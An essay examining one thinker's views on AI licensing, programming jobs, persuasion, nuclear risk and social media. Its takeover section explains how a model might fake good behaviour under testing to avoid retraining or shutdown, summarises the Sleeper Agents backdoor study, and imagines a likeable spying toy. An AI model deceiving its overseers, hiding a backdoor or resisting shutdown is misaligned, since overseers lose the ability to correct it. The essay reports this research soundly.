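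AMPL is also hard to reconcile with open source, because open-source terms let anyone use the work for any purpose, including making money. The Common Pile, a training dataset of openly licensed text, excludes everything with a non-commercial restriction, The Decoder reported. By the same standard, it would have to exclude the teacher's essay. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI’s Licensing Challenge* describes OpenMDW, a licence for AI models that doesn't require derivative models to carry the same terms, so that developers can combine models freely. A developer whose data came with thousands of different AMPL terms wouldn't have that freedom.

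Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open-source AI developers should obey the same copyright rules as everybody else. He would exempt nonprofit scientific research if, among other conditions, its products stay non-commercial. Wang's terms for educators and researchers would have a similar effect, but authors would choose whether to apply them.

AMPL looks most practical for companies that want a model that won't get them sued and would prefer one trained on work whose authors have agreed to its use. Wang mentions this use almost in passing. These companies, which are the sort that buy from Anaconda, have a reason to respect AMPL's terms even if no court makes them.

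### Fewer beginners

Wang thinks programmers should take an interest because their work is in the same position. People who released open-source code allowed others to reuse it, but never explicitly agreed to its use in training models that write code. He compares them with voice actors, who may sign away the rights to a recording and then find that the buyer can train a model to imitate them, so each job could make the next one less likely.

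Wang predicted that two or three very senior engineers would direct a group of AI systems, perhaps with some junior help from lower-wage countries. Programmers wouldn't disappear, but pay would fall sharply for software engineers and for the people who keep computer systems running. He expected the tools to become "shockingly good" within about three years.

He has been right so far about AI's ability. The research organisation METR measures the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues put the best model at about 50 minutes and found that the figure had been doubling every seven months. METR later estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Even if the figure doubles only every seven months,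 it would reach about two working days by the end of 2026.

The effect on programmers' speed is less certain. Rutt thought AI made him at least three times as fast. In a randomised trial that METR researchers published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had sped them up by 20%. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what agents can do now, but it is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates.

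The best evidence on jobs supports half of Wang's forecast. By mid-2025, American companies were hiring fewer beginners, but the general fall in salaries that he expected had not arrived. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined American payroll records and found that pay had hardly changed. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had not fallen. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic probably explain part of the fall. But across the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment still fell in relative terms after the researchers allowed for shocks that hit whole companies.

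Wang and Rutt also disagreed about which skills would keep their value. Rutt said that for a new AI project he would hire one brilliant architect, a couple of Python programmers and two or three philosophers, because directing a language model takes skill with language. Wang partly agreed, but he thought his own advantage came from experience, which had taught him to divide a job into pieces that the AI could do and he could check. Rutt replied that that advantage might last only a few years. If Wang is right, companies will still need people with that experience, and it isn't clear where they will find them once they stop hiring beginners.

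## AI's dangers and society's ability to reason about them

Wang's fear of concentrated power also shapes how he ranks the dangers of AI. In his Plutopia interview of August 2026, he said he doesn't worry much about Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. According to the host's summary, he worries more about surveillance, persuasion, unequal access to the technology and algorithms that manipulate people.

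His example is the Furby, a furry talking toy from the late 1990s. He said anyone who seriously wanted to take over humanity with AI would build something "super cute" that children loved, because people would recognise anything that looked like a film villain as an enemy and fight it. The toy would spy on the family's conversations and nudge their decisions. Spying makes the nudges more effective, since a company that knows a child is lonely on Sunday evenings can have the toy choose that time to suggest buying it a companion.

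### How well AI persuades

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested AI persuasion in three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, though with chatbots instead of toys. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and those in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 language models set up to change their minds. The researchers then compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

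Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and a well-chosen prompt increased it by up to 27%. The most heavily optimised version moved opinions by about 16 points on average. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

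These results support Wang's fear of persuasion but not his explanation of it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 16*, from 2019, he argued that social media is more dangerous than television because it can give each person a tailored version of the world, but tailoring made little difference in the experiments. Years with a toy that knows the family might still have more effect than a single conversation about politics, but Wang offers no evidence of this.

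Rutt expected people to build up resistance, as they had to email frauds. Wang replied that many people who have been fooled a couple of times will stop trusting anything that reaches them through a screen. He predicted that these people, whom he calls "digital vassals", will then drop out of public life while others make the decisions. The link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy makes this fear more plausible, because blanket distrust is a reasonable response to a fluent source that is often wrong.

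### AI and nuclear weapons

Wang also warned against using poorly understood, probabilistic systems in military decisions, drawing on a Vatican summit about AI and nuclear weapons. The summit was almost certainly the assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts held at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, from 14 to 16 July 2026. Pugwash, a scientists' disarmament group that helped to organise the meeting, describes a mix of laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and people from the AI industry in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026). Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports more than 200 participants. She doesn't mention Wang, and the assembly's declaration lists no signatories, so it isn't clear whether he took part.

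A probabilistic system gives an answer that its training makes likely, and it may answer differently the next time. That is tolerable in many jobs, but such a system is unusually badly suited to nuclear warning because real attacks are so rare. Suppose it examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year and wrongly classifies one as an attack. It is right 99.99% of the time but still raises an alarm every year, and every alarm so far would have been false because nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at another country. Engineers therefore also have no real attacks on which to train or test it.

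The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command. A government could follow the rule on final decisions and still leave an officer with five minutes, a confident recommendation from a machine and no way to check it. Wang's warning is broader than this rule because it also covers systems that only advise. *Humanity at the Threshold* partly addresses the officer's problem by urging states to allow more time for decisions and to give up plans to launch as soon as they detect an attack.

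AI might also help prevent nuclear war by supporting human decisions. An attendee from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and emerging technology, reported that participants had discussed this possibility. AI support seems most promising for slow work, such as searching satellite pictures for signs that a country is breaking a treaty, because analysts would have weeks to catch a mistake.

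### Running ahead and running away

Wang is closer to people who fear advanced AI than his dismissal of Skynet suggests. In January 2025 he told The Jim Rutt Show that he wanted to revive the word "cybernetics", which refers to systems that sense the world, predict what will happen, act, and then check the result. Early computing grew partly out of such systems, including those that kept a battleship's guns on target as the ship rolled.

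Wang's main example is the fighter jet. The F-16 is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer constantly corrects its flight to keep it in the air. Wang considers this arrangement, called "fly-by-wire", a "pleasant fiction" because it lets pilots feel that they are moving the plane when they are really telling a computer where they want to go. Some jets will even fly themselves while an unconscious pilot recovers. Wang thinks information systems are outpacing people in the same way and "could run away from us". He acknowledged that this comes close to the fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, will destroy humanity.

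The jet shows that a machine can act faster than a person, but it is a poor example of a machine escaping human control. Its computer has a simple goal that engineers can test, and its speed makes the plane safer. A social media feed also reacts faster than its users, but its usual goal is to hold their attention, which may not be what they want. So the danger depends not just on a system's speed but on whether people can tell it what they want, see whether it is doing that, and stop it if it isn't. Those who take the risk of extinction seriously doubt that people will be able to do this with much more capable AI.

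### A takeover that nobody notices

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is one of them. In September 2026 he personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. He considers current models low-risk, so the estimate is mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

The usual argument for such estimates starts with how developers train models. They reward certain behaviour, but they can't reliably tell from a model's weights what it is aiming at. A model with a long-term aim will usually have a better chance of achieving it if nobody retrains the model or switches it off. A model that worked this out, and detected that developers were testing it, would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it.

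Hubinger and colleagues tested one part of this argument in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and one method taught the models to hide it better. The experiment doesn't show that models would develop such hidden behavior without being deliberately trained to.

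Developers might also have little time to find such problems. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, Clarke reported. They feared that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The Vatican participants wanted governments to forbid fully automated self-improvement unless people could monitor and halt it.

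Wang's Furby example doesn't answer any of this, because an AI with bad aims could behave like the clever conqueror he describes, making itself likeable and useful until people depended on it. If he is right that a takeover wouldn't look like the films, the absence of killer robots is no reassurance. Wang mainly fears people who use AI to control other people, while Hubinger also has to consider an AI that nobody controls. People who had handed their decisions to systems they couldn't inspect would struggle to resist either.

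Wang could still defend his ranking by pointing out that surveillance and manipulation are already happening, but a ranking of dangers should also account for how bad each one would be. Even a 0.1% risk that everyone dies amounts to about eight million expected deaths. Nobody can check Hubinger's figure against past cases, so people can reasonably think it is too high. But Wang would have to argue that it is too high by a very large factor, and he doesn't appear to have done so.

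### For or against

In 2026 Wang complained to Rutt, in *EP 343 Worldviews*, that conversations about AI keep coming down to whether people are for or against it. This leaves out positions like that of the 1,300 signatories, many of whom build the technology whose pace they want governments to be able to control.

Wang makes the same objection to treating AI as a weapon that one country must have and its rivals must not. He asks Rutt to imagine a liver and a pancreas fighting each other, and both resenting the lungs because there are two of them, when the body needs them all. The analogy vividly illustrates pointless rivalry, but it doesn't fully fit countries, because a liver can't outlive the body, whereas a government may believe, sometimes correctly, that it will do better if its rival fails.

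Earlier in the same conversation, Wang mentioned that the immune system attacks cancer cells, which take resources at the expense of the rest of the body. Bodies therefore don't rely on goodwill among their cells. For countries, the nearest equivalent is a way to catch those that break an agreement. The Vatican participants proposed something similar when they called for governments and companies to slow frontier AI together and verify that the others were doing so. Wang's comparison therefore supports inspections at least as well as it supports a change of attitude.

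### Why people can't work it out together

Wang traces poor debate to the loss of collective sensemaking, the process by which a group works out what is happening and what to do about it. When Rutt asked him in 2019 what sense-making meant, Wang said that most people make a flood of information fit what they already believe, so that it doesn't surprise or offend them. Ideally, he said, they would build a picture of the world accurate enough that acting on it brought the results they wanted. This is the same cybernetic loop, with people in place of the computer, and Wang in effect thinks the public's loop is breaking down while the machines' loops speed up.

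Nobody can understand a whole society alone, so people have to rely on one another. Even Wang, who has a physics degree and has built software companies, told Rutt that he doesn't think he understands the world. In 2019 Rutt described a friend who had emailed to ask whether a story about gun control was true. Rutt spent five minutes checking and confirmed that it was, so the friend could rely on Rutt's judgment. Wang replied that trust is 90% of the signal in such an exchange. But the internet's designers built it to move data between computers, and it carries messages from friends and swindlers in the same way.

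In his 2026 account, unpunished cheating destroys this trust. Members of any cooperating group can cheat, perhaps by hanging back during a hunt or taking extra meat. Wang argues that tribes in which everyone cheated died out, and that even a strong leader had to be careful, because several weaker people could throw stones at him from a safe distance. Today people can move their money, change their identity and leave, so cheats keep their gains and join forces. When people see a pastor spend the collection on private jets, they conclude that only fools are honest, and they lose someone who might have helped them understand the world.

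Wang's history is speculative and somewhat idealizes small communities. They have often protected powerful cheats, and modern courts and auditors can catch swindlers no village could have reached. The weaker claim, that people stop cooperating when they see others get away with cheating, is easier to believe.

People also need joint attention, which means that many of them attend to the same thing and know that the others are doing so too. Wang compares it to an hour with all of a company's senior executives, which nobody would waste, or to an Amber Alert, the message sent to every phone in an area when a child has been abducted. Suppose everyone in a town has read privately that a bridge is unsafe. Each person may do nothing because they don't know whether anyone else is worried. If someone announces the problem at a town meeting, they all learn that the others know, and they can act together.

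Wang says that society let this shared attention be badly damaged. He explained this in 2019 by saying that television sent everyone the same message and social media doesn't. But in the same conversation, he also blamed about 60 years of mass media for replacing people's ties to their neighbours with celebrities and brands. Together, his accounts suggest that broadcasting gave people something in common to watch but weakened their reasons to trust one another, and that social media then took away the common view without restoring the trust. Rutt didn't want to return to 1975 either, because he thought the few networks and newspapers that kept out nonsense would probably have kept out gay liberation too.

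In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 092*, from 2023, Wang argued that meaning comes from choices that have consequences. Such a choice permanently changes something, and the person who makes it can see the effect and its cause. Picking one of 200 shampoos in a drugstore, Rutt's example, hardly qualifies. Wang calls such decisions "as if" choices. People can trace the consequences of their choices further if they understand the world better or have friends they trust to help them. On this view, a society that can't make sense of things together will also find life less meaningful.

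By 2026 Wang had added that people surrender their real choices a moment at a time, for instance by swiping to the next picture or getting angry about the controversy of the day. He calls these "micro-abdications" and thinks they add up to the social ills everyone complains about. This is hard to reconcile with his view of manipulation, since the better designers are at capturing attention, the less sense it makes to blame users for losing it. But Wang can't drop either claim. If people had no freedom left, nobody could carry out his remedies.

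### What the evidence on social media can show

Wang's case against social media rests almost entirely on analogies and anecdotes. The best experiments give it mixed support. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had a random subset of each group deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the American vote. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall measure of political knowledge. People who left seemed to know less about general news, though they may also have believed less online misinformation. The effects on polarisation were close to zero.

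The content of the feed may matter more than whether people use the platform. In a study published in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants felt about two points warmer towards the other party, on a 100-point scale, when the extension moved posts hostile to that party or to democratic norms further down, and cooler by a similar amount when it moved them up.

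Neither team tested Wang's claim that social media destroyed joint attention. People who leave Facebook for six weeks still live among people who stayed, so the experiment can't show what the platform does to a whole society. Asking people whether they have heard of an event doesn't show whether they think everyone else has. A researcher could ask both questions and compare places or periods with different media. Until somebody does, Wang's claim rests mainly on his comparison with meetings and alerts.

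### Wang's remedies

Wang made his most practical suggestions in 2019. He wanted social media users to help set the norms of their own conversations. On Twitter, for example, they could share block lists and give extra weight to lists kept by people they followed. He also suggested reviving the old broadcasting idea of equal time for accounts with as many followers as a television network has viewers. The experiment on X lends some support to his belief that small changes to the software can matter. The researchers made their changes without the company's help.

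Wang didn't expect the big platforms to make such changes, because their directors answer to shareholders. Rutt suggested a rival that charged a couple of dollars a month and so had no need to hold anyone's attention. Wang replied that this wouldn't work for Facebook, because the people most able to pay are also worth the most to advertisers. He preferred software that passes data directly between users, so that its makers wouldn't have to run servers for everybody or sell advertising to pay for them. He put some of his own money into this idea, supporting several projects including a browser called Beaker, which its developers stopped working on in 2022. Bluesky, which he also backed, now lets users subscribe to one another's block lists.

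In 2023 Wang put more hope in "networked tribes", groups that form online around shared values, as open-source programmers do. He admitted that conspiracy theorists find each other in the same way. Their groups can have plenty of trust and joint attention and still be wrong, so a tribe also needs members willing to listen to outsiders.

The remedies he suggested to Rutt in 2026 are less concrete. One is inner work such as meditation, which he compares to keeping the James Webb Space Telescope's instruments very cold so that they can detect faint light. A calmer person might likewise notice when a post is making them angry and ask why. That could well help, but users would have to do more while the companies carry on as before.

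His other idea, aimed at companies, is a currency that records harm alongside profit, so that a firm could earn $100 and also score minus five million for its effect on human thriving. He was appalled that a Netflix executive had named sleep as the company's biggest competitor, and under his scheme the lost sleep would appear in the accounts. But somebody would have to decide how much an hour of sleep is worth and how many of the lost hours were Netflix's fault. The public would also have to accept those figures, and Wang complains that it can no longer agree on much simpler facts.
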